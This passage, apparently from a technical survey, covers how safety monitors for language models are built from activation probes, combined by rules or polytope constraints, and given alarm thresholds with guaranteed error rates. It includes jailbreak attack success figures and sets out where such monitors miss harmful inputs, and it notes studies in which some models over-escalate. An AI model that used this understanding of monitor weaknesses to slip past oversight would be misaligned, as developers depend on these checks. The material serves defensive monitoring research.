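Adding probes shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone. For two classes whose true values differ by σ, and Gaussian errors, the AUROC is:

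| Correlation between errors | One probe | Average of 10 | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.830 | 0.841 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.772 |

Averaging helps only if the probes make different mistakes. If developers train ten probes on data where most harmful requests are hostile, all ten will partly detect hostility, and so will their average. Similarly, as Noël added framings, his reliability coefficient levelled off because every framing used the same test prompts.

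At a single layer, the average of several linear probes is another linear probe, with the average weight vector and the average offset. The boundary stays flat, but its direction is less noisy. Averaging probes from different layers gives a linear probe on those layers' activations joined end to end.

Fitting the weights can also remove some shared errors. Suppose the probe at layer 10 gives T + N, where T is harm and N is hostility, and the probe at layer 20 gives T + 2N. Their average is T + 1.5N, but twice the first minus the second is T. A fitting procedure can find those weights only if harm and hostility vary separately in the training data.

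Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, combined layers in two stages. They fitted a predictor to each layer, projected the activations onto the directions it had found, and trained a second predictor on the projections from all layers. With linear regression at both stages, their accuracy at detecting hallucinations (invented content) with Llama-3.1-8B was:

| Test | Best single layer | All layers |
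|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

The clearest gain is on the general version of HaluEval, using directions learned from question answering. The FAVA result is uncertain by about 4 points either way. HaluEval-Wild, where the task is to classify queries likely to cause hallucination by type, has only 50 test queries per split, so the loss there is two or three queries.

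Later comparisons suggest that much of the benefit of combining layers comes from not having to choose one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. On all six models, an all-layer probe beat the better of the middle-layer and last-layer probes by 0.024 to 0.033 in AUROC. But the best single layer may be neither of those. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the best layer for a truth probe on seven sizes of Qwen2.5 was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. With 100,000 labels, probing that layer instead of the last lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085, so a probe on a better-chosen layer might have matched the all-layer probes.

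*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared all-layer probes with probes at 80% of the model's depth. The probes predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's response unsafe.

| Probe and dataset | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Linear, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.892 |
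| Small neural network, BeaverTails | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Small neural network, Toxic-chat | 0.835 | 0.729 |

The linear probes' AUROCs differ by no more than their standard errors. The neural networks did much worse with all layers, possibly because the input was far longer and there were only 600 training prompts.

Averaging also assumes that the probes measure the same concept. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, choosing one deception probe to use on all datasets raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because the matching used the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that targeted probes often help when the type of deception is known beforehand. An average can hide what a specialised probe detects. If a lie scores 4 on one probe and 0 on nine others, its average is only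 0.4, so an alarm that any single probe can trigger would be more likely to catch it.

### Composing simple concepts by a rule

A monitor can apply a rule to the outputs of several probes, such as "raise an alarm if any probe fires". *GAVEL* (2026) builds safety monitors from such rules. It trains detectors for simple elements of behaviour and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a developer might catch financial scams over the phone by combining detectors for posing as a human, making threats and discussing payment tools. Developers can write a new rule without training a probe on examples of the whole behaviour, but they must also assume that the rule defines that behaviour correctly.

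Some rules are weighted sums with a threshold. If three detectors each output 1 or 0, all three elements are present when the outputs sum to more than 2.5, and at least one is present when they sum to more than 0.5. Lee and Kondor tested conjunctions of three grammatical properties, such as a word being a noun, singular and a subject. A weighted sum of probe scores had an AUROC between 0.956 and 0.993, and adding products of scores improved it by at most 2 points.

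A weighted sum of two properties can't be used to tell whether they match, for the same reason that no linear probe could detect "exactly one of the two" in the weapon and school example. Let a be 1 if a sentence's subject is singular and −1 if it is plural, and let b do the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when ab is 1. Any weighted sum of a and b averages zero over the two agreeing pairs and over the two disagreeing pairs, so no threshold can separate agreement from disagreement. When Lee and Kondor embedded two such variables in 64-dimensional synthetic data, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic probe had 1.000.

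They then tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410m, a small open model. They trained probes for simple properties such as number and tense, and paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, so that features of a shared sentence couldn't reveal the answer.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums, of probe scores or raw activations | About 0.70 |
| Bilinear probe on raw activations | 0.730 |
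| Hard rule on the probes' thresholded scores | 0.805 |
| Quadratic combination of probe scores | 0.863 |

The weighted sums probably beat chance because singular words are more common than plural ones, so most agreeing pairs are singular and the class averages differ. The hard rule loses information by treating a barely plural score the same as a clearly plural one. The quadratic combination keeps the scores and multiplies them, using only nine inputs.

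The comparison with raw activations unfairly favors the probe scores. If the model stores number along a direction v, and the two words have activations h and h′ with 1,024 entries each, then (v·h)(v·h′) involves every entry of h multiplied by every entry of h′, or over a million products. The bilinear probe used only the 1,024 products of matching entries, so it could compute (v·h)(v·h′) exactly only if a single entry stored number. The probe scores also had extra supervision from the labels used to train the number probes.

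More flexibility did not always help. With a larger set of 60 probe scores on the same model, a weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.755 and a full quadratic 0.872. A much smaller rule, one product of two weighted sums plus linear terms, reached 0.955. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it had probably overfitted. Lee and Kondor also needed a product for a safety task in which the alarm should sound if a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The weighted sum scored 0.906 and the product 0.976. The added complexity does not help with a single property, such as truth. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, adding a hidden layer to the probe changed AUROC by −0.001 on average across 13 models.

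The agreement experiment also shows that an accurate composed boundary does not certify that the model represents the concept. Pythia never processed these subjects and verbs together, so it could not have represented whether they agreed. The probes read number from each activation, and the rule then computed agreement outside the model.

### How component errors reach the result

Suppose a rule uses five components, each wrong on 2% of inputs, and any component error makes the result wrong. The result's error rate is then the chance that at least one component errs. It can't be lower than the largest component rate or higher than the sum of the rates:

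max(ε₁, …, ε₅) ≤ error ≤ ε₁ + … + ε₅

| Where the components err | Error of the result |
|---|---|
| All on the same inputs | 2% |
| Independently | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% |
| Never on the same input | 10% |

Correlated errors help here because they leave more inputs on which no probe makes an error, although they are a problem for averaging. The upper limit of 10% holds even if the errors are not independent, so it is the safe figure to use in a certificate.

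Under some rules, errors can mask each other. If a detector misreads both the subject and the verb, its result for agreement is still correct. If each reading is independently wrong 2% of the time, the result is wrong 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time, slightly less than the 4% limit. Masking is much stronger when an alarm requires all five elements to be present. On a request that contains none of them, a false alarm occurs only if all five detectors err at once. On a request that contains all five, a single miss prevents the alarm, so 9.6% of these requests are missed if the errors are independent. An alarm that requires only one element has the opposite problem, with false alarms on up to 10% of harmless requests. Detection and false alarms need separate bounds because a single error rate for the whole rule can hide these differences.

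These bounds hold only if the component error rates are measured on the inputs on which the rule will run. A number probe that Lee and Kondor fitted to Pythia-410m had a balanced accuracy of 0.929. If it misread 7.1% of subjects and 7.1% of verbs, a matching rule could be wrong on at most 14.2% of pairs. The hard rule's balanced error was 19.5%, so a bound based on the probe's published accuracy would have been too low. The number probes behind the rule may have done worse on these subjects and verbs, or their thresholds may have been poorly placed.

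A rule can also fail when every component is right. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, study this in models that train on answers composed from their own solutions to smaller problems. One of their rules adds long numbers in blocks and writes the block sums side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it correctly finds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then returns 33105 instead of 3405, because it ignores the carry. The bound therefore needs another term:

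error ≤ ε₁ + … + ε₅ + ε(rule)

where the last term is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the wrong answer from correct components. A scam rule that requires threats has such an error whenever a scammer uses flattery instead.

Discarding the inputs where a rule is known to fail leaves a gap in coverage. In another task from Shin and colleagues, a model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves. They filtered out strings where a longer run crossed the join. The remaining labels were correct, but the trained model's accuracy was still close to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either half. If a certificate for an alarm excludes difficult inputs, it must specify what happens to those inputs when the alarm is in use.

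### Intersecting half-spaces

Each side of a linear probe's boundary is called a half-space. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe region with several such boundaries, in a method called the Safety Polytope. An input counts as safe only if its features f satisfy every constraint:

w₁·f ≤ t₁, w₂·f ≤ t₂, …, w_K·f ≤ t_K

An input is unsafe if it violates any one of the constraints. Training needs only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". It pushes safe examples inside all the constraints and each unsafe example outside at least one.

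Several flat boundaries together can separate cases that one cannot. In the agreement example, the constraints a − b ≤ 1 and b − a ≤ 1 both hold for agreeing pairs, and one of them fails for each disagreeing pair. Combining probes this way adds the assumption that the safe region is convex, meaning that every point between two safe points is also safe. If safe requests score 0 and 2 along the only relevant direction, and unsafe ones score 1, no set of linear constraints can admit the safe requests and exclude the unsafe ones.

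Chen and colleagues relax this assumption by passing the activations through a "concept encoder", a linear layer followed by a step that sets negative values to zero. The safe region is convex in the encoder's output but need not be convex in the activations. On Ministral-8B, adding the encoder reduced the attack success rate from 51.5% with constraints on the raw activations to 1.7%, but on Qwen2-1.5B it made little difference.

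They used the polytope as a defence against jailbreaks by moving any activation that left the safe region back inside it. They trained on examples from the three most effective attack methods for each model and tested on nine methods. They also trained a neural network classifier of the same size.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, polytope | Polytope accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
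|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The neural network classified inputs more accurately, but steering with it defended the models less well. Attack success depends on both the boundary and the edit, so it can't be used as the boundary's error rate as an alarm. Part of the defence may also come from damage to the output, since the steered model wrote incoherent text under many attacks, particularly on Ministral. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, but ordinary exam questions should rarely trigger the edit.

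If each constraint, or facet, corresponded to a type of harm, an auditor could tell from the violated facet which type an input involved. Chen and colleagues compared the facets with 14 harm categories not used in training. Without the encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight categories, but the associations were more selective when the encoder was included. When they masked words in texts about child abuse, one facet responded most to bullying and another to sexual content.

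This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish what the facets represent. The researchers scaled the associations so that every category's best facet scored 1, even if no facet predicted the category well. A keyword detector would also respond to masked words. Many facets rarely activated on the training data. Training rewards only the overall verdict, so different sets of facets can fit the same labels equally well, and a facet need not match a concept people have a name for.

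*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by training a separate polytope for each harm category. With randomly chosen starting directions, the polytopes for a small Qwen model needed 5 to 25 constraints per category, and for some categories many were near-duplicates. When the researchers took features and starting directions from a sparse autoencoder, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned version ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%.

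The result does not show that these categories need two boundaries. Uehara and colleagues describe a sweep of constraint counts that starts at two, and the score they used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster. One constraint, which would be an ordinary linear probe on the same features, might work equally well. On the small model, using fewer constraints also reduced accuracy in 9 of 14 categories relative to the best random start, including a drop from 93.1% to 83.3% for child abuse.

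Each polytope now has a name from the labels, but its two facets are still unnamed. Combining the categories raises the number of false alarms. If each of 14 polytopes wrongly flagged 2% of safe inputs, together they would flag between 2% and 28%, or 24.6% if their errors were independent. High accuracy in every category is therefore a poor guide to how often the combined monitor would interrupt ordinary users. Uehara and colleagues tested only on data like the training data and left adversarial prompts for later work.

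### Certifying the parts or the whole

A developer can certify a combined boundary part by part or test the whole boundary as a single classifier. Showing with 95% confidence that the whole boundary's error rate is at most 5% takes 59 random inputs if the boundary classifies them all correctly, because a boundary with a higher true error rate would do so less than 5% of the time.

Certifying five components takes far more work. To keep their total error rate to at most 5%, each must have an error rate of at most 1%. The five certificates must also all hold, which requires 99% confidence in each. That takes 459 inputs without a mistake, each with five labels. This still doesn't cover errors in the rule, which must be tested separately on inputs labelled for the composed concept.

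Testing the combined boundary as a whole is usually better for averages and polytopes, because their parts have no separate use. It also suits monitors that combine a probe with a text classifier, and boundaries computed from separate estimates of beliefs and values. The test must use new inputs. The certificate covers only the finished boundary, so replacing one probe or moving one threshold requires another test. It also doesn't show that each part detects what its name suggests. For example, a monitor could pass even if its "threat" detector responds to capital letters.

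Certifying the individual detectors makes more sense when developers reuse them in many rules, or when the combined behaviour is too rare to test. A company may have thousands of examples of threats and payment requests but only three of a new kind of scam that combines them. It can bound the detectors' errors on the ordinary examples, but it has to assume that they work as well on the scam.

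## Decision boundaries computed from separately estimated beliefs, values or choices

A trained probe learns a decision boundary from examples of the decision. An auditor can also estimate the ingredients of the decision and compute where the model should switch. Suppose a model handles customers' requests by itself but can pass any of them to a human reviewer. It should escalate when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of the review:

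p·L > c

Here p is the probability that acting alone causes harm, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of escalating. If a mistake would cost $1,000 and a review costs $50, the model should escalate once p exceeds 5%.

The auditor might estimate p and L by using probes, asking the model, or observing its choices. If the model follows the rule, the boundary computed from these estimates is the model's own decision boundary. Otherwise, it only describes what the model ought to do.

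### How the errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the boundary is

log p + log L − log c = 0

Suppose the auditor knows c, and the estimates of log p and log L each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the estimates of p and L are typically off by about 30%. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the error in the boundary has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to √(0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.52. A positive correlation is likely if, for example, alarming language in a request inflates both estimates.

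An uncertainty of 0.42 means that the estimated expected loss could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (e to the power 1.96 × 0.42). If a review costs $50, the auditor can therefore be confident of the right decision only when the estimated loss is above about $115 or below about $22.

More data can shrink these errors, but it can't correct a wrong rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a fuller escalation rule that allows for an unreliable reviewer and for the work the model would still have to do. In the notation used here, the model should escalate when

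p·L > c + (1 − q)L − r

where q is the chance that the reviewer gets the answer right and r is the cost of finishing the job without help. If q is 95% and r is negligible, the right-hand side in the example is $100 instead of $50, so the model should escalate at a p of 10%, not 5%. The simple rule is off by log 2, or 0.69. A hundred times as much data would cut the estimation error from 0.42 to 0.04, but the total error would fall only from 0.81 to 0.69.

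### Whether models follow the rule

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then either acted on it or escalated. To separate each model's threshold from its beliefs, the researchers told it how accurate such predictions were (for instance, 91%) and estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Under the cost rule, that accuracy should be 1 − c/L.

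The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. At 53%, a model behaves as if a mistake is about twice as bad as a review, and at 91%, as if it is eleven times as bad. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even when the prediction is certain to be right. No assumption about how much worse a mistake is than a review can explain this.

Stating the costs didn't always help. When the prompt said that a mistake costs four times as much as a review, which makes the right threshold 75%, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% when the prompt gave no costs. An auditor who computed the model's boundary from the stated costs and accuracy would have mispredicted over a third of the model's decisions. When the model was given the costs and also allowed to reason, it made the right choice 78.8% of the time.

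A model's belief can also change when the prompt states the costs of errors. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) first asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, such as the chance that a student would drop out. It then added the costs of each error and asked for a probability and a decision together. When the models answered without reasoning, adding the costs shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for sampling noise. In one example, the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out exceeds 0.091, so a shift of 0.16 or more could easily reverse the decision.

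Measuring the belief in the same prompt as the costs avoids this problem, but between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model gave in the same response, so the rule was a poor description of how these models decided.

The rule works much better for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about the same case, for instance about a patient who might have kidney disease. From some of the answers, they inferred a single degree of belief, z. They then predicted decisions from z and the threshold τ implied by the instructions:

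log-odds of acting = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The instructions described the same thresholds in three ways: as a probability, as the costs of two errors, and as a bet. The researchers fitted α and β on two of these and tested on the third. They also tested on new subject areas. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance in the new decisions. Since one formula covered thresholds from 5% to 33%, this is good evidence that a computed boundary can follow changes in the stakes.

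Weaker models switched at thresholds that differed from the instructed one and depended on the wording. They often needed a stronger belief to act when acting meant placing a bet. Beliefs also varied between runs. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, differences in the reasoning a model wrote accounted for about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for the same case. An estimate of p from one conversation may therefore be wrong for another.

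### Inferring beliefs and values from choices

An auditor who doesn't trust stated probabilities could try to infer p and L from the model's choices, but many combinations of p and L fit the same choices. A model that assigns a 10% chance to losing $500 and one that assigns a 20% chance to losing $250 both have an expected loss of $50, so under the rule they make the same decision at every value of c. More choices of this kind would determine the product p·L, but not p and L separately. The estimates of log p and log L would have large errors that cancel when the two are added.

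Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies this problem in a more general model. Each option r has an expected utility η(r), which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its subjective probability. The odds of choosing option r over option s are given by

log[P(r)/P(s)] = α[η(r) − η(s)]

where α measures how closely the choices follow expected utility. At α = 0 they are random. Beliefs and utilities affect the choices only through η, so different combinations can again produce nearly the same behaviour.

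In simulations, Helzner recovered α well but not the underlying beliefs or utilities. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27.1%. To separate utilities from beliefs, he replaced half of the 50 choices with lotteries with stated probabilities, leaving only the utilities unknown. Enough varied lotteries would identify the utilities in principle, but these narrowed the utilities' uncertainty intervals by only about 0.8%. Lotteries designed for the purpose might do better.

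In his experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose among 30 insurance claims or 30 gambles, which provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. The beliefs in his statistical model had 64 or 96 free parameters, so no number of repeated choices among the same items could determine them.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to predict. The product p·L is enough to predict the effect of raising c from $50 to $60. But if an insurance policy limits the loss to $200, the first model in the example has an expected loss of $20 and the second has $40, so at a review cost of $30 only the second should escalate. The auditor needs to know p separately to predict that difference.

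### Finding the switching point by bisection

If the model follows the rule, its decision switches where the cost c equals p·L, so an auditor can measure this product by varying c, without estimating p or L separately. The auditor starts with one cost at which the model escalates and another at which it doesn't, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the switch. Ten rounds narrow a range of $1,000 to about a dollar.

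Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used bisection on choices between a fixed sum of money now and a larger sum after a fixed delay. They varied the delayed sum up to 20 times the immediate one. They tested two Qwen3 models under two personas, an adult with a stable job and a heroin user in treatment. The table shows how many of 27 trials had a switching point.

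| Model and persona | Answering at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 | 13 |

In one trial without a switching point, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. A model can also be too patient to switch, as when Qwen3-8B once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. In such cases the auditor should report the range tested and not treat its edge as the switching point.

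A model can have a precise switching point without having a stable preference. In one trial, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched when the delayed sum was $925. Its written reasoning was almost identical both times and argued for taking the money now. Bisection assumes that the answer changes only once as the offer improves, and that it depends on the offer, not its presentation. Answers from a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, often violate the second assumption. On investment questions with deadlines of one to five years, it gave the same answer in both option orders for at most 6% of pairs.

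Switching points can also test whether a rule describes a model's choices. In a common formula for patience, a sum A paid after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where k is the discount rate. If the model is indifferent between that sum and V today, then k = (A/V − 1)/D, and every trial should give the same k if the formula holds. For Qwen3-4B with the stable-job persona, answering at once, the median k was 0.018 and the highest was 0.657. The standard scoring of the same questionnaire gave 0.0025. For a choice between $50 now and a payment in 100 days, a rate of 0.0025 puts the switching point at $62.50 and a rate of 0.018 puts it at $140. No single discount rate describes this model, so a boundary computed from one would often be far from the actual switching point.

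### From choices to the logit margin

Each step of a bisection uses only the sign of the logit margin. When no switch occurs, the size of the margin is useful because it shows how close the model is to switching. If improving an offer steadily shrinks the margin without changing its sign, the model responds to the offer, but not enough to change its answer. If the margin stays the same, the model is not responding to the offer.

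In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) measured the margin in a game where Gemma-2-9B picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They told the model in some prompts that choosing 3 would cause pain, and in others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model almost never chose 3 when told it would cause pain, however mild, so bisecting on pain intensity would probably have found no switching point.

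The margin is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", after pooling different spellings of each digit. The baseline margin was 1.25, which gives "2" a probability of 78%, counting only those two answers.

They then steered the model's activations at layer 15. Moving one unit along the output direction, which is the vector for "2" minus the vector for "3", changed the margin by about 0.41, so three units towards "3" would be enough to reach the switching point. A direction that separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts had far less effect. It perfectly classified the prompts used to fit it, but moving 200 units towards pain only lowered the margin to −0.31.

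Small pushes along this direction had no measured effect, but rounding may explain that. The reported margins are all multiples of 1/32 (about 0.03), and the average effect over the full range implies that a push of two units would change the margin by less than 0.02. Even that average effect is over 50 times weaker than the effect of the output direction.

To assemble a boundary, an auditor needs to know how the model trades one ingredient against another, as well as having an accurate reading of each. A pain probe might detect perfectly that an option involves pain, but it can't measure how much pain the model will accept for an extra point. Switching points and margins can measure that exchange rate.

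### A trained probe and an assembled boundary for the same decision

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to computing a decision boundary from activations. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, must fetch a key and open a door in a small grid. Probes estimate the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether it has opened the door. The researchers also use the agent's moves to infer how much it values each state. Together, these estimates imply a best move.

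The inferred values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before the agent reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. These predictions used the true state, so the misses must come from the values or the rule, not from errors in the position probe. By contrast, when the researchers stopped the agent at the last checkpoint in its reasoning and compared the logits for the four moves, the highest logit always matched the move the agent made. We would expect this from the margin identity, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the move.

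Okcu and colleagues also measured how much less valuable the chosen move was than the best move under the decoded belief. This "belief-action gap" fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the position probe became less accurate. They conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper. But they fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, and the later values predicted moves better, so the better fit may explain part of the drop.

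None of these studies compared a probe trained on a decision with a boundary assembled for the same decision. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a probe that distinguishes immediate from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy, but on a different model from the ones they bisected.

In the escalation example, suppose the model follows the rule p·L > c exactly, and log(p·L) is centred on the boundary for a $50 review, with a standard deviation of 1 across requests. A probe trained on decisions at that cost reproduces them perfectly, while the assembled boundary has an independent error of 0.42 on each request.

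| Share of decisions predicted wrongly | Review costs $50 | Review costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0% | 26% |
| Assembled boundary | 13% | 10% |

At the original cost, the probe is clearly better. Testing it on new requests could certify how often it agrees with the model's decisions on similar requests, even if nobody knows how the model decides. But the probe was trained at only one value of c. When c doubles from $50 to $100, the probe still predicts escalation for every request with an expected loss between those amounts, although the model now handles those requests itself. The auditor could retrain the probe on decisions made at several costs. Raising the probe's threshold by log 2 would also work if its score measured log(p·L), but making that assumption amounts to assembling the boundary.

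The assembled boundary adjusts to the new cost without new training data, provided the rule is right. If the model waits until p·L exceeds 2c, the assembled boundary is wrong on 26% of requests even at the original cost. A probe trained on the model's decisions would learn the higher boundary.

Estimating a model's beliefs and its decision threshold separately can also show which one needs correcting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its own accuracy but had a very cautious threshold, so it could have escalated about as often as a well-calibrated model with a moderate threshold. A probe for escalation would not distinguish the two models. This matters to developers because correcting only Mixtral's overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

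Developers can sometimes correct a model's decision rule by training it to follow the right one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation. It then made the right choice in every case but one, where the two costs were exactly equal. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the model applied the right rule to a wrong figure it had made up, and its score fell to about 84%.

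Such training doesn't always carry over to new descriptions of the costs. After Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned their models to answer without reasoning, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief when the costs were presented in an unfamiliar form. An auditor should therefore test an assembled boundary against the model's decisions, at several costs and in several wordings, before using it to predict those decisions when the costs change.

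## Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A probe needs a threshold to work as an alarm. If the threshold is set so that 5% of held-out negative cases, such as harmless requests, score above it, the true false-alarm rate can still exceed 5%, because the highest scores in the sample may be lower than usual by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with about 500 negatives each time. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less, and cross-validation did no better. A guarantee requires a somewhat higher threshold, and how much higher depends on the number of negatives.

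### Thresholds from ranked scores

Suppose we have n negative cases and raise an alarm only when a new case scores higher than all of them. Let q be the score that a share α of all negative cases exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above α only if our threshold is below q, which means that all n sampled cases scored below q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below δ, we need

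(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

(The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative.) For a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so we need 59 negatives. At the same confidence, we need 29 for a 10% rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

With more negatives, the threshold can be lower. If we use the r-th highest score, the true rate is above α only if fewer than r of the sampled cases score above q. The chance of that is

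Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

and we choose the largest r that keeps it at or below δ. With 100 negatives and a 5% target, the chance is 0.6% for the highest score, 3.7% for the second highest and 11.8% for the third, so the second highest becomes the threshold. Its expected false-alarm rate is only about 2%. With 372 negatives we can use the 12th highest score, which has an expected rate of 3.2%. A larger calibration set therefore brings the threshold closer to the target and lets the alarm catch more positive cases.

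The guarantee is that at least 95% of randomly drawn calibration sets would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less. It assumes that the calibration and deployment negatives are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the probe was fixed before anyone scored the calibration cases. The 5% limit applies to the average over all negatives, so the rate for one group of users can still be much higher.

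Detection needs a separate guarantee, which the same argument can provide when applied to positive cases. For example, a threshold just below the lowest score of 14 positives detects at least 80% of positives with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044, which is below 0.05. An alarm has both guarantees only if a single threshold meets both conditions, and there may be no such threshold.

If many negatives share the threshold score, an alarm that includes ties could flag all of them, so the rule has to require a strictly higher score. This can make the alarm miss many more positives. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) screened emails with language models, and GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores. A threshold chosen on validation data for a 1% false-alarm rate gave 1.5% and caught 88.7% of malicious or unwanted emails. A threshold with a guarantee had to move up to the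 next available score, where it caught 56.4%. Ordinary probe scores rarely tie, but rounding them could create the same problem.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods also use ranks, but their usual guarantee is weaker. They give each new case a p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration negatives that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm when p is at most α. If the new case is a negative from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance of an alarm is at most α. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain, this argument needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution satisfy it automatically.

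By this standard, 19 negatives are enough for a 5% false-alarm rate, because a new negative outscores all 19 with probability 1/20. But that probability is an average over calibration samples as well as new cases, and an operator has only one calibration sample, whose threshold could give a much higher rate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses a beta distribution to describe how the rate varies across calibration samples. The conformal guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution. The upper tail of the distribution gives the probability that a calibration sample produces a rate far above 5%.

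| Negatives | Conformal threshold | Chance that its true rate exceeds 5% | 95%-confidence threshold | Chance that its true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 38% | None | – |
| 59 | Third highest | 43% | Highest | 4.8% |
| 99 | Fifth highest | 44% | Second highest | 3.9% |

With more negative calibration examples, a conformal threshold misses its target false-alarm rate by less, but not less often. When Bista and colleagues set a conformal threshold for 1% false alarms on a fine-tuned BERT classifier, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every calibration size. Its standard deviation across samples fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 negatives to 0.2 with 1,000.

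Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared conformal and high-confidence guarantees on monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. As expected, the conformal threshold raised alarms more readily, and it caught more wrong answers on mathematical problems. They suggest the high-confidence version when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data. An operator with a fixed review budget usually wants the high-confidence version too, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, and the sample actually drawn may lead to more reviews than the budget covers.

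### What counts as one case

An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and a monitor may read the activations each time. If each reading has a false-alarm rate p and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Readings per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per reading | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

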